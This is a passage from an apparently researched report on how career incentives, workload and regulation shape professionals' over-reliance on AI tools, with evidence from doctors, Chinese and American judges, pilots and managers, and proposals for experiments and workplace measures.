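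Most continuing education for doctors and lawyers is instead measured by hours of attendance. California, for example, requires 50 hours of courses every two years from doctors and 25 hours every three years from lawyers. A professional who wants to keep a licence has little reason to do more than attend, and a doctor could spend more time on courses than Qazi's participants did without ever seeing an AI make a mistake. Specialist doctors also face periodic assessment, which is closer to the pilots' system, but it mainly tests medical knowledge rather than whether they notice a tool's errors.

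Employers have the same difficulty with their own courses. In February 2026 newspapers reported that KPMG's Australian firm had fined a partner A$10,000 for using AI to cheat on an internal course about AI. One case doesn't show how common such cheating is, but it does show that a certificate may be poor evidence of what a person has learned, even when the person is senior and has a lot to lose. The Deloitte team whose report cited nonexistent books had also received training on the limits of AI, and nobody has suggested that its members cheated.

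The multitask model from the discussion of promotion helps explain why course hours might achieve so little. An employer or regulator that counts completed courses rewards people for completing them, whether or not they check AI outputs well. To reward checking, it would have to test checking, for example by giving professionals ten AI outputs, three of which contain errors, and scoring both the errors they catch and the correct outputs they reject. If only caught errors counted, people could pass by rejecting everything.

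This comparison does not show that recurrent simulator checks make pilots less prone to over-reliance than doctors, because the work, the tools and the consequences all differ. A pilot's simulator can reproduce the main emergencies fairly completely, whereas a lawyer may meet a new kind of AI mistake whenever the provider updates the model. A course based on last year's mistakes could leave lawyers checking for invented cases when the tool now cites real cases for points they do not support.

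### Losing the skill needed to check

Experience protects only as long as the skill behind it lasts. If a doctor lets an AI do the looking for several years, u in the formula above may fall, and the doctor may miss errors that were once easy to catch. A senior doctor could then keep the confidence that came with long experience after losing some of the skill.

The most direct evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality. The centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but doctors still performed some colonoscopies without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those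 done without it in the three months after.

The detection rate in these procedures fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or six fewer patients in every 100 (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). According to Sánchez, all 19 doctors were experienced, so seniority did not prevent the decline, whatever caused it.

The doctors may not have lost skill. They were not assigned at random to work with AI, and the patients or the season could have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the centres also became much busier. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they were as skilled as before. This explanation would fit the attention-and-workload view, but the AI would be responsible only if it had caused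 the extra work.

Alternatively, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than an ability. Someone who expects a marker to appear on the screen may search less actively when working without AI. A habit might return within a week of working without it, while a lost skill could take months to rebuild. Three months of data can't distinguish between these two explanations. Researchers could follow the same doctors for longer, or record where they look during the procedure.

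A fall in unaided detection is also not over-reliance as defined here, because these procedures had no AI output to accept. It still matters because the same doctors have to notice what the AI misses when they use it. It does not show that patients would be better off without AI. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, a gain more than twice the loss in Poland.

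Doctors could protect their skills by regularly turning the AI off, but their careers may discourage it. Suppose a doctor has the detection rates in that trial and works without AI in one procedure out of five. The doctor's recorded rate would fall from 54.8% to about 51.9%, which would look worse than the rates of colleagues who always used AI. A hospital could leave these procedures out of its quality statistics, but the patients would still be worse off, because about 14 in every 100 would have had an adenoma found with AI but would have none found without it. Pilots avoid this trade-off by practising in simulators, and doctors could similarly do some of their practice on recorded colonoscopies, where missing an adenoma would not harm a patient.

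## Do countries differ because their careers differ?

A judge in China who departs from what the court's software recommends may have to explain the decision to people who influence their next promotion. An American judge who does the same usually answers to an appeal court and, in many states, to voters. If careers affect how carefully professionals check AI, judges in the two countries should use it differently. But they also differ in law, politics, workload and software, and no published study appears to have counted how often judges in either country accept an AI's mistakes.

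### How China's courts score their judges

Chinese courts have scored judges' performance since the late 1990s. China Justice Observer's *Performance Appraisal* (2019) describes a national scheme with 31 indicators. Eleven measured fairness, mainly by how often higher courts changed a ruling or sent it back for retrial. Ten measured efficiency, for example by the number of cases closed, and ten measured how completely a ruling ended the dispute.

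Courts and judges tried to improve their results on the indicators, as the multitask model would predict. Some courts refused new cases at the end of the year to raise their share of closed cases, and some judges pressed litigants to settle or withdraw.

The Supreme People's Court has since loosened the scheme. It was using 26 indicators in mid-2024, according to China Daily's *SPC holds consultation meeting on judicial adjudication data analysis for H1* (2024), and its president, Zhang Jun, told courts not to burden frontline judges unnecessarily. A revision that year cut the number of indicators and ended rankings between courts, according to Bao's student thesis, *Bridging or Widening the Gap?* (2026). But the court was still comparing results with set benchmarks in 2025, according to China Daily's *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters* (2025).

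Mistakes also affect judges individually. Courts review rulings that a higher court has reversed, and a finding of error can reduce a judge's bonus and chance of promotion. In many urban courts, a judge earns about one merit point for closing 100 cases without a reversal, and a single "major flaw" can cancel that point. A reversal doesn't always count as a mistake. The leaders of the judge's own court make the final decision, and many frontline judges believe that these leaders go easier on cooperative colleagues. Judges therefore have reason to avoid reversals and to stay on good terms with their leaders.

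### The cost of disagreeing with the software

Since July 2020, Chinese judges have had to search for similar past cases in several situations, such as when no legal rule clearly applies or when a court leader is supervising the case. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo used fieldwork and documents to study the software used for these searches. It selects the "similar" cases, often by criteria that court authorities set. Some systems warn judges when a draft differs from earlier rulings or official guidelines, and some propose a correction. Judges must justify the difference to court leaders before proceeding. Judges in one Jiangsu province court, where software can draft an entire judgment, described its output as "multiple-choice justice".

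The duty to justify changes the arithmetic of cover. Earlier, q was the chance that the AI is wrong, F the personal cost of wrongly following it and O the personal cost of wrongly overriding it. Now add J, the cost of explaining a departure, which the judge pays even when the departure is correct. Overriding is the safer choice only when

q > (O + J) / (F + O)

If F and O are both 1, for example, a J of 0.2 raises the threshold from 50% to 60%.

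The duty to explain matters most when the judge is certain that the software is wrong. Such a judge could safely override the software if no explanation were required, but now overriding is safe only if the burden of explaining (J) is smaller than the expected penalty for following a wrong recommendation (F). Suppose that the penalty for a discovered mistake is 1 unit, but that higher courts discover only one in ten of the mistakes judges make by following the software. F is then 0.1, so a judge whose J is 0.2 will follow a recommendation that they know is wrong. Bail judges in Kentucky also had to give a reason for overriding a recommendation, but a few words were enough, so J was probably close to zero.

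Nobody has measured J in China. It may be small in ordinary work, since by official estimates trial judges or panels sign off on more than 98% of cases without triggering further supervision. But that figure could also be high because judges conform to avoid supervision.

F may also be larger than in this example. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) reports that the country's top judge warned against over-reliance on AI and said that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. If courts apply that principle strictly, following the software won't protect a judge from blame. Chinese judges therefore have career reasons both to check the software and to agree with it, and we can't tell from the rules alone which reasons are stronger.

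### Pressure without error rates

Luo's evidence documents pressure to conform but does not include error rates, so it can't show how often judges over-rely on the software. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) has a similar limit. It describes platforms for supervising judges in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin, but it uses official reports on model projects and does not examine how court staff use the platforms in practice.

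The most detailed figures come from Shanghai, where a system called "206" helps prosecutors and judges with criminal cases. *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026) uses data from the city's prosecution service. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. Cases with AI support also took 23% less time.

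The figures show how often judges agreed with the recommendations, but not whether they over-relied on the AI, because there is no agreed right sentence to compare with each recommendation. The higher acceptance rate might mean that judges deferred to the AI. It might also mean that the system, which learned from past verdicts, helped prosecutors predict what judges would have decided anyway. Prosecutors may also have used it more in routine cases.

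Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives more reason for concern. Prosecutors who had seen the system's suggested sentence found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified doing so. The system's complexity also made it easy to shift the blame for a mistake, which fits the cover account. Anchoring on the suggested sentence does not need a career explanation, because people with no job at stake also anchor on numbers.

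Judges don't always follow the rules, either. The Supreme People's Court publishes "Guiding Cases" that lower courts must consult and follow in similar disputes. By the end of 2022, more than half of China's 3,500 or so courts had never cited one. In a large sample of cases from 2019 to 2021 that involved Guiding Cases, judges failed to respond to a litigant's citation about two thirds of the time, although the rules require a response. When litigants asked for a similar-case search or submitted similar cases, judges ignored the request or submission about 85% of the time.

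These figures give reason to doubt that every judge obeys the system, but they are weak evidence that judges resist AI. A judge can run a search, or follow a past case, without mentioning it in the judgment. The figures also concern cases that litigants raised, and a judge may find it easier to ignore a litigant than an alert that court leaders will ask about.

Some judges instead protect themselves by informally asking a higher court how to decide a case before they rule, a practice much older than the software. In one contract dispute, an appeal court reversed a judge who had done this. The judge told the reviewers that an even higher court had approved the decision beforehand, and they found no error. A judge with such backing can depart from the software's recommendation with less risk. The example suggests that some deference to software in China may really be deference to the senior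 judges who decide what it recommends.

Tools within China also differ in how much of the decision they leave to the judge. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a process in Shenzhen in which the judge reaches an initial decision, a language model writes the reasoning, and the judge revises the text. This order protects the judge's first view from the model's influence. However, it may remove another safeguard. Judges who have to write out their reasons sometimes find that the reasons don't support the decision, and they may miss this when the writing is done by a model that can produce a plausible argument for either side.

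### Judges in other systems

Some of the difference between countries may come from who can find a mistake. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare China's courts with those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The three common-law countries mostly rely on the opposing side to expose errors in individual cases, and on sanctions afterwards. Chinese courts rely more on central oversight of the whole system. In the common-law countries, transparency therefore tends to mean that the parties can challenge an AI's output, while in China it tends to mean that supervisors can see what judges are doing.

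Wu and Lin report that defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the 206 system and often don't know that prosecutors are using it. These lawyers have the strongest motive to find the system's mistakes but can't look for them, so prosecutors and judges run less risk to their careers, perhaps much less, when they accept one.

Lim and Akdemir also ask why common-law judges tend to see AI as a threat to their authority while Chinese judges do not. Part of their answer is that common-law judges are the custodians of precedent, whereas Chinese judges welcome AI as a way to standardise rulings. A judge whose standing depends on individual reasoning has more to lose by appearing to copy a machine. This explanation resembles the image account, but it concerns the status of a whole profession more than an individual's promotion. It has limits, because American judges use algorithms for bail and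 sentencing.

Elections put a different kind of pressure on American judges. The bail judges followed more detention recommendations just before an election, which shows that conformity doesn't require a judicial bureaucracy. Federal judges face neither elections nor a promotion committee that scores their rulings. Most of those surveyed use AI for work, according to Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says*, and 45% said their court administration had provided no training in it. These answers measure use and training, so they don't show whether life tenure makes judges more careful or less.

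Japan would in some ways be a better comparison with China. Most Japanese judges join the judiciary early in their careers, serve renewable ten-year terms and depend on a central office for their postings. But Japan began experimenting with electronic courts only in 2019, as Papagianneas notes, long after China had started digitising its own. If Japanese judges were found to defer less to software, that could be because they had less software to use.

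### What the international surveys measured

Surveys cover many more countries than the research on judges, but most of them measure attitudes or exposure. In *Who lets AI take over?*, Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026) analysed a 2023 online survey of 30,994 adults in 35 countries. Respondents said whether they would use an AI as a companion, a mental-health adviser, a teacher for their child or a doctor. On average, 45% were willing to let an AI doctor diagnose them, ranging from 26% to 71% across countries.

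Personal characteristics explained only part of the variation. When Yankouskaya and colleagues controlled for gender, anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, optimism and trust in online information, the variance between countries fell by about 28%. The most and least willing countries still differed by nearly 30 percentage points.

This is a large gap in attitudes among the public, most of whom were imagining themselves as patients, parents or users. It doesn't show how doctors respond when an AI's diagnosis is wrong. Patients who are willing to use AI aren't necessarily careless, either. Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest that people may accept AI where doctors and teachers are scarce, which could be a sensible choice. Their model included no national conditions, so they could not test this explanation or one based on careers.

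Radu (2026), in *AI Decision Bias Risk Among European Managers*, studied people closer to the subject of this report. Radu used answers that 7,637 managers and supervisors in 28 countries gave to the European Social Survey in 2022–2023, and placed 30.9% of them in a group at high risk of biased decisions with AI. Managers belonged to this group if they met three conditions:

- they used the internet for at least four hours on a typical day;
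- they rated their freedom to organise their own work at 7 or more out of 10;
- they rated their influence over their organisation's policies at 7 or more out of 10.

None of these conditions involves AI. A manager who spends four hours a day on email and video calls could qualify without ever having used a chatbot. Radu acknowledges that the index measures the conditions for bias, not bias itself. Freedom at work also may not belong in a measure of risk, because a manager with more authority is freer to reject bad advice. Radu found that internet use was by far the strongest predictor of being in the group, but this was almost inevitable because it is part of the definition.

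Yankouskaya and colleagues found that people in Sweden and the United Kingdom were among the least willing to hand these roles to AI, but Radu's index places both countries among the most exposed, with 41.7% of Swedish managers and 39.9% of British managers in the high-risk group. Both results can be right, because someone can be online all day and still not want an AI doctor. But treating both as measures of over-reliance would lead to opposite conclusions about Swedish careers.

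A 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, came closer to measuring conduct. Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 57% said they had hidden their use of AI or presented its work as their own. Skipping a check is not always over-reliance, since the output may have been right or the task trivial. These figures also combine all the countries, so they can't show whether employees check more under one career system than another.

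### Pilots and a nine-country experiment

Comparing people in the same profession removes some of these difficulties. Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt (1997) surveyed nearly 6,000 airline pilots from 12 nations about cockpit automation. The pilots did similar work with similar aircraft, yet their attitudes differed widely. The range of agreement was about four times as wide between nations as between airlines in the same nation.

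National culture seems to explain that result better than anything an employer does. However, airlines in one country often share licensing rules, labour law and promotion customs, so careers also vary more between countries than within them. The survey can't separate the effects of culture from those of careers. It also measured what pilots thought of automation, and pilots who like automation may still check it carefully.

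Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, instead observed the decisions of 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national-security context. Participants had help from a human or an AI described as either more or less competent. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most.

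A curve of this kind could produce differences between countries that are unrelated to careers. If most people in one country know almost nothing about AI and most people in another know a little, the second country will show more automation bias. That difference could then disappear as people in both countries learn more. The participants were members of the public who had no commander to satisfy or promotion to lose, so the experiment is better evidence for this explanation than for or against an effect of careers.

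### Explanations that compete with careers

Culture is the most familiar alternative explanation. Yankouskaya and colleagues point to "tightness", or how strictly a society enforces its norms and punishes people who break them. They suggest that handing decisions to AI may feel more legitimate in tighter cultures, where people expect formal rules to govern decisions. Politics may matter too. In surveys from 47 countries, people in more democratic countries tended to trust and accept AI less, even after allowing for differences in AI literacy. But these explanations overlap with careers. For example, a workplace that penalises people for departing from an AI recommendation is one way a society enforces its norms.

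Workload could explain much of what happens in Chinese courts. Judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. If a judge works 250 eight-hour days a year, the average time per case fell from about four hours to 2.7. AI took over some of the work, so judges may not be checking less. But if they are, the reason may be lack of time rather than fear of their superiors.

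Researchers can't solve this problem just by comparing judges with equal workloads. Chinese courts count closed cases when they score judges, so the career system may be one cause of the workload. If so, the comparison would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

AI tools may also work better in some languages than in others. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 5% of its answers in English and 15% in another language, and professionals working in each language miss 30% of those mistakes. The English speakers will let through 1.5 errors per 100 answers and the others 4.5, although both groups are equally careful. A fair comparison would measure the share of wrong answers that people accept, using mistakes that are equally easy to spot.

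In some countries, survey respondents are also more inclined to agree with whatever statement they read. Suppose that 40% of people in two countries would really accept an AI doctor. If a third of the remaining 60% in one country agree out of politeness or habit, the survey will show 60% acceptance there and 40% in the other. In Yankouskaya's survey, agreeing with any of the four statements counted as willingness to use AI, so a habit of agreeing would raise all four results. Including some statements that rejected AI would have helped to reveal this habit.

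### The same task under two promotion systems

Comparing organisations within one country avoids many of these problems. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes case studies of air defence in the US Army and the US Navy, which share a language, a government and much of a culture. But the two services use different weapons in different settings, so a difference in how their operators rely on automation could come from the equipment.

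An experiment could keep the task and the tool the same and change only the reward. Germany and the German-speaking part of Switzerland would be good places to run it, because their judges share a written language but have different careers. German judges usually hold permanent posts in a career service, while most Swiss judges serve fixed terms and need re-election. Judges from both countries would decide the same 40 short cases under an invented statute, so that neither group knew the law better. An AI would supply a draft decision in each case, and ten of the drafts would contain an error that judges could find by checking the case file.

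Within each country, the researchers would randomly assign judges to one of two scoring rules. One would reward the number of cases finished, and the other would reward accuracy, counting both the wrong drafts judges corrected and the right ones they kept. The scores would need real consequences, such as a place in the judge's personnel file or a recommendation for a sought-after post. As in the proposed experiment with radiologists, another group would work without AI.

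The table shows three possible results for two countries, A and B. In all three, judges in A accept 40% of wrong drafts when scored on speed, and judges in B accept 20% when scored on accuracy. If A normally rewarded speed and B normally rewarded accuracy, a simple comparison of the two countries would show the same 20-point gap in all three cases.

| What explains the gap | Country | Wrong drafts accepted, scored on speed | Wrong drafts accepted, scored on accuracy |
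|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reward | A | 40% | 20% |
| | B | 40% | 20% |
| Only other national differences | A | 40% | 40% |
| | B | 20% | 20% |
| Both | A | 40% | 28% |
| | B | 32% | 20% |

In the last case, changing the reward moves the result by 12 points in each country, and the remaining 8 points come from something else.

A scoring rule applied for one afternoon would still reproduce the incentives of a career poorly. A judge who has spent 15 years avoiding disagreement with superiors may keep doing so whatever the researchers promise. Career systems also affect who becomes a judge and who stays. If cautious people prefer a career service, the researchers would count their caution as a national difference, even though the career system helped select them.

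A trial inside China's courts could test the duty to justify departures over a longer period. In some courts, chosen at random, only the judge would see a deviation alert. In the others, the judge would also have to explain the departure to court leaders, as now. The law, language, software and appraisal system would be the same in both groups. Researchers have run a randomised trial of JudgeGPT, an AI tool for judges, in Pakistan, which suggests that court systems can be willing to take part in such research. The comparisons suggested earlier, based on Accenture's European exemption and on publication rules in China's hospitals, would lack random assignment.

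The Chinese trial would have to randomise whole courts, because judges who share the same leaders are likely to behave alike. If each court had 20 judges and 5% of the variation in their behaviour came from differences between courts, the trial would need almost twice as many judges as one that randomised them individually (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95). Counting how often judges departed from the software's recommendations would not show whether they were correcting its mistakes or adding their own, so independent reviewers would assess a sample of rulings without knowing what the software had recommended or which group the court was in.

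## What this implies for deploying AI in high-stakes work

Hospitals, courts and firms have to decide how their staff should use AI before anyone has run trials like these. Several regulators and courts have written rules for this. Most current rules tell individuals to be careful, rather than changing what they gain or lose by checking AI output, through promotion, blame or workload.

### What the rules now require

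The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, the courts and medicine. In the European Commission's online copy, *Article 14* requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing such a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

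Arguably, an overseer whose career suffers with every override lacks the "authority" Article 26 requires, and one with 90 seconds per case lacks the "support". But the article doesn't mention promotion, discipline or workload, and it leaves employers free to organise their own resources.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the supplier, while the employer controls the overseers' workload and working conditions. A supplier might treat the duty as a requirement to print a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that both parties should have to take effective measures, but they expect this to be hard to enforce, because a single decision rarely proves that someone was biased and in many cases nobody can establish what the right decision was.

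The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also weakened an AI literacy duty that was already in force. Employers previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, without guaranteeing that anyone reaches a particular level. Even the older wording did not require employers to measure what staff knew, according to the European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*. An employer can therefore comply without checking whether its staff can spot an error.

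In July 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 to guide lawyers' use of AI. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, and managers must set policies and train their staff. It also allows lawyers who bill by the hour to charge for time spent reviewing an AI's draft, which lowers the cost of checking. However, a lawyer who finishes much faster with AI may have to reduce a flat fee, and the lower fee may leave less time for review.

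Two federal appeals courts have taken opposite approaches to false citations. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed that lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had reviewed everything it produced. Many lawyers objected that existing rules already covered the problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024). The court dropped the proposal in June 2024 and warned in its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise punishable offence.

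In November 2026, the Tenth Circuit adopted a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). From the start of 2027, the court can respond to violations by striking the document, dismissing the appeal or imposing a fine.

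Because of this difference, researchers could test the rule by sampling appeals from both circuits, before and after it takes effect, and counting the false citations. Damien Charlotin, who maintains the database of such cases, found that they had already become less common worldwide in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. If researchers looked only at the Tenth Circuit, the rule could therefore seem effective even if it did nothing.

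Life tenure doesn't protect a judge from every consequence of misusing AI. In October 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out an injunction by a Mississippi judge whose staff had used AI, and gave the case to another judge. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the orders had cited fabricated parties and quotations and a nonexistent case. The judge stayed in office but was publicly rebuked for what Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* describes as careless use of AI.

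The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software more than the doctors who use it. Its guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, advises developers to explain a tool's inputs, logic and supporting evidence so that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation themselves. This may make recommendations easier to check, but the FDA does not control how hospitals promote doctors or how many patients those doctors must see.

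Aviation rules go furthest. A 2022 FAA advisory circular recommends that airlines train pilots to monitor automated systems and give pilots chances to fly by hand. A binding 1981 rule protects pilots' attention by banning non-essential tasks during taxi, take-off, landing and most flight below 10,000 feet. The FAA's reporting programmes also limit punishment for honest mistakes. None of these measures was designed for modern AI. In Europe, the 2026 regulation requires officials to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

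| Rule or guidance | Promotion | Blame | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight | No | Indirectly, through logs | Perhaps, through "necessary support" |
| EU AI Act, AI literacy | No | No | No |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | No | Yes, including for supervisors | Slightly, through billing for review |
| Fifth Circuit decision | No | Yes, restates existing liability | No |
| Tenth Circuit rule | No | Yes, with new certification and penalties | No |
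| FDA guidance | No | No | No |
| FAA rules and guidance | No | Yes, protects people who report mistakes | Yes, restricts distracting tasks |

### Measures an employer could take

None of these rules affects promotion, so employers would have to change it themselves. The table lists eight measures that the competing accounts suggest. "Inference alone" means no study appears to have tested whether the measure makes professionals accept fewer wrong answers from AI.

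| Measure | How it could reduce over-reliance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's | People have a view of their own to compare with the advice | Short experiments |
| Setting time aside for checking | Checks displace less of the work that counts | Short experiments |
| Testing staff with known errors | Staff expect errors and learn which ones they miss | Inference alone |
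| Retraining on real failures | Staff learn when the tool is likely to be wrong | One small experiment |
| Auditing accepted advice as well as overrides | Following the AI no longer avoids scrutiny | Inference alone |
| Protecting well-reasoned overrides | Disagreeing with the AI becomes less risky | Inference alone |
| Promoting on checked quality, not log-ins | Careful work helps a career | Inference alone for promotion; mixed results for payments |
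| Non-punitive error reporting | One person's mistake warns everyone else | Inference alone |

**Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's advice** is among the best-supported ways to reduce over-reliance. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 199 people chose ingredient substitutions with an AI's help. They over-relied on it less when the design made them think before accepting its advice, for example by choosing first, than when it just showed them the advice and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so staff may resist them.

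Having professionals record a provisional answer before they see the AI's can also cause under-reliance. In a 2022 study, Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They took no longer overall, which suggests the extra step adds little time. But some radiologists might record a hasty first opinion only because having one on record would look good to a jury.

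**Time set aside for checking** reduces the burden of each check, which is k in the earlier arithmetic. In an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), giving people more time per decision weakened their tendency to stick with an AI's wrong prediction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) applies the same concern to government offices, where time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational to defer to the AI.

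Spending two extra minutes on each of 60 scans would add two hours to a radiologist's day, so a hospital would probably have to reserve the extra minutes for doubtful cases. If it left its daily target unchanged, radiologists would have good reason to use that time to clear the backlog.

**Testing staff with known errors** has a precedent in airport security, where software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. One reason to test staff this way is that people often miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found in 2005 that volunteers searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A good AI's errors are also rare. Spatola reports that people who had come to rely on an AI's direct answers later failed to notice even obvious mistakes, and recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after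 repeated exposure.

Regular tests with planted errors might not help people catch the AI's real ones. People might learn to recognise only the planted errors, or become so suspicious that they reject good advice. An employer would also have to keep planted errors from reaching patients or clients, most simply by running the tests on old cases, away from live work.

**Retraining on real failures** would use the mistakes that these tests and ordinary work reveal. The best evidence for it is the small experiment in which people who had seen an aid fail later checked it more. The main difficulty is keeping the lessons current, since a software update may remove old errors and introduce new ones. Dramatic examples could also make people overreact, as some bail judges did.

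When only overrides need a written reason, staff have an incentive to follow the tool. **Auditing accepted advice** as well as overrides, using a random sample of both, would reduce that incentive. Audits take experts' time, and an auditor who sees the AI's answer first may make the same mistake as the person under review. Staff might also start rejecting good advice to avoid looking dependent, as the freelancers on Upwork did. Auditors should therefore judge whether each decision was right, without scoring people on how often they agreed with the AI.

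**Protecting well-reasoned overrides** would lower O, what a professional personally stands to lose by wrongly overriding the AI. The best related evidence is Tian Lu's field experiment in lending, described in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already very accurate, and following it was usually sensible. Loan officers who could also see which factors had driven its recommendation did not disagree with it much more often, but they chose better when to disagree, typically when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other. The collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without a significant rise in risky approvals.

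Lu varied what loan officers could see, but not what happened to them after a bad override. The experiment therefore shows that selective overrides can help, but not that protecting officers who override the AI makes them more selective. Excessive disagreement with the AI made decisions worse, and a promise of protection could encourage more of it, especially if staff learned that any plausible reason would be accepted.

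**Promotion based on checked quality** would reward work that log-in counts don't measure. Experiments show that small payments can change how people use AI, with mixed effects on accuracy, but nobody seems to have tested a promotion rule. Experts would have to review a sample of each candidate's work. Candidates might then avoid difficult cases, so the reviewers would need to allow for difficulty or assign the cases themselves.

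### What aviation's reporting systems can and cannot teach

Aviation has long used non-punitive reporting. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system where pilots and others can report mistakes and hazards. Under FAA policy, someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. Many airlines also run their own programmes, in which the airline, the union and the FAA jointly decide how to respond to each report.

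Reporting systems that grant immunity can weaken the incentive to check, because reducing the penalty for an error lowers L, the loss from missing it. But reports can also strengthen that incentive by raising p, the perceived chance of an error, because a pilot who reads about ten failures of a system has more reason to expect another. Immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, which limits the loss of deterrence. Whether the gain exceeds the loss with AI tools is an open question.

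A more serious problem with using reports to detect over-reliance is that people who accept an AI's wrong answer usually don't know it's wrong, so the most important errors are never reported. Airlines can find some of these errors in flight data, but a hospital or law firm would need audits. Reporting would work better for near misses, where someone noticed the AI's mistake just in time.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety. In a 1996 study of hospital drug errors, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing units had more recorded errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to report them. Rewarding departments for having few reports would soon discourage reporting. Managers would also have to pay people to read the reports and fix the problems, or staff would stop reporting.

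### A hospital introduces an AI reader

If a hospital in the EU buys an AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans, the AI will probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes the agreement to keep medical devices in that category. However, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt them from most of the Act.

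The hospital reads 20,000 of these scans a year, and 2,000 show a bleed. The AI misses 5% of the bleeds and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other scans. The hospital first runs the AI for several months without showing radiologists its results. The table shows what the hospital might find, scaled to a full year.

| AI's result | Scans | Radiologists right without seeing it | Radiologists right after seeing it |
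|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleed | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| False alarm | 900 | 855 | 810 |
| Correct alarm | 1,900 | 1,748 | 1,843 |
| Correct all-clear | 17,100 | 16,758 | 16,929 |

The AI helps overall. With it, radiologists miss 97 bleeds instead of 172 and report 261 nonexistent bleeds instead of 387. But the first two rows show over-reliance if a reasonable check would have caught the AI's errors. When the AI misses a bleed, radiologists are a quarter less likely to catch it than they would be alone.

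The third and fourth rows would show under-reliance. Radiologists still dismiss 57 correct alarms. If that number rose to 152, they would find no more of these bleeds than they did without the AI. The overall agreement rate of about 95% would not show either problem.

The radiologist and the AI disagree on about 1,100 scans a year, and these are easy to find. The 40 bleeds that both missed are hard to find because they are among nearly 17,000 scans that both called clear. A random sample of 1,000 of those scans would contain only two or three of the bleeds.

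The hospital could therefore run a second AI from another supplier over these scans and review the 500 rated most suspicious, plus 1,000 others chosen at random in case both AIs miss the same problems. It would also review 400 of the alarms that radiologists accepted. Later scans and readmissions would reveal some further misses. With the disagreements, that makes about 3,000 reviews. At four minutes each, they would take 200 hours, or about an eighth of one radiologist's working year.

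The reviewers should not know what the AI or the first radiologist concluded, or what later happened to the patient, because a bleed looks obvious to someone who knows it is there. If a reviewer found an error, two more radiologists would read the scan, mixed into a batch of ordinary scans. The hospital would count the error as over-reliance only if at least one of those two radiologists also found it.

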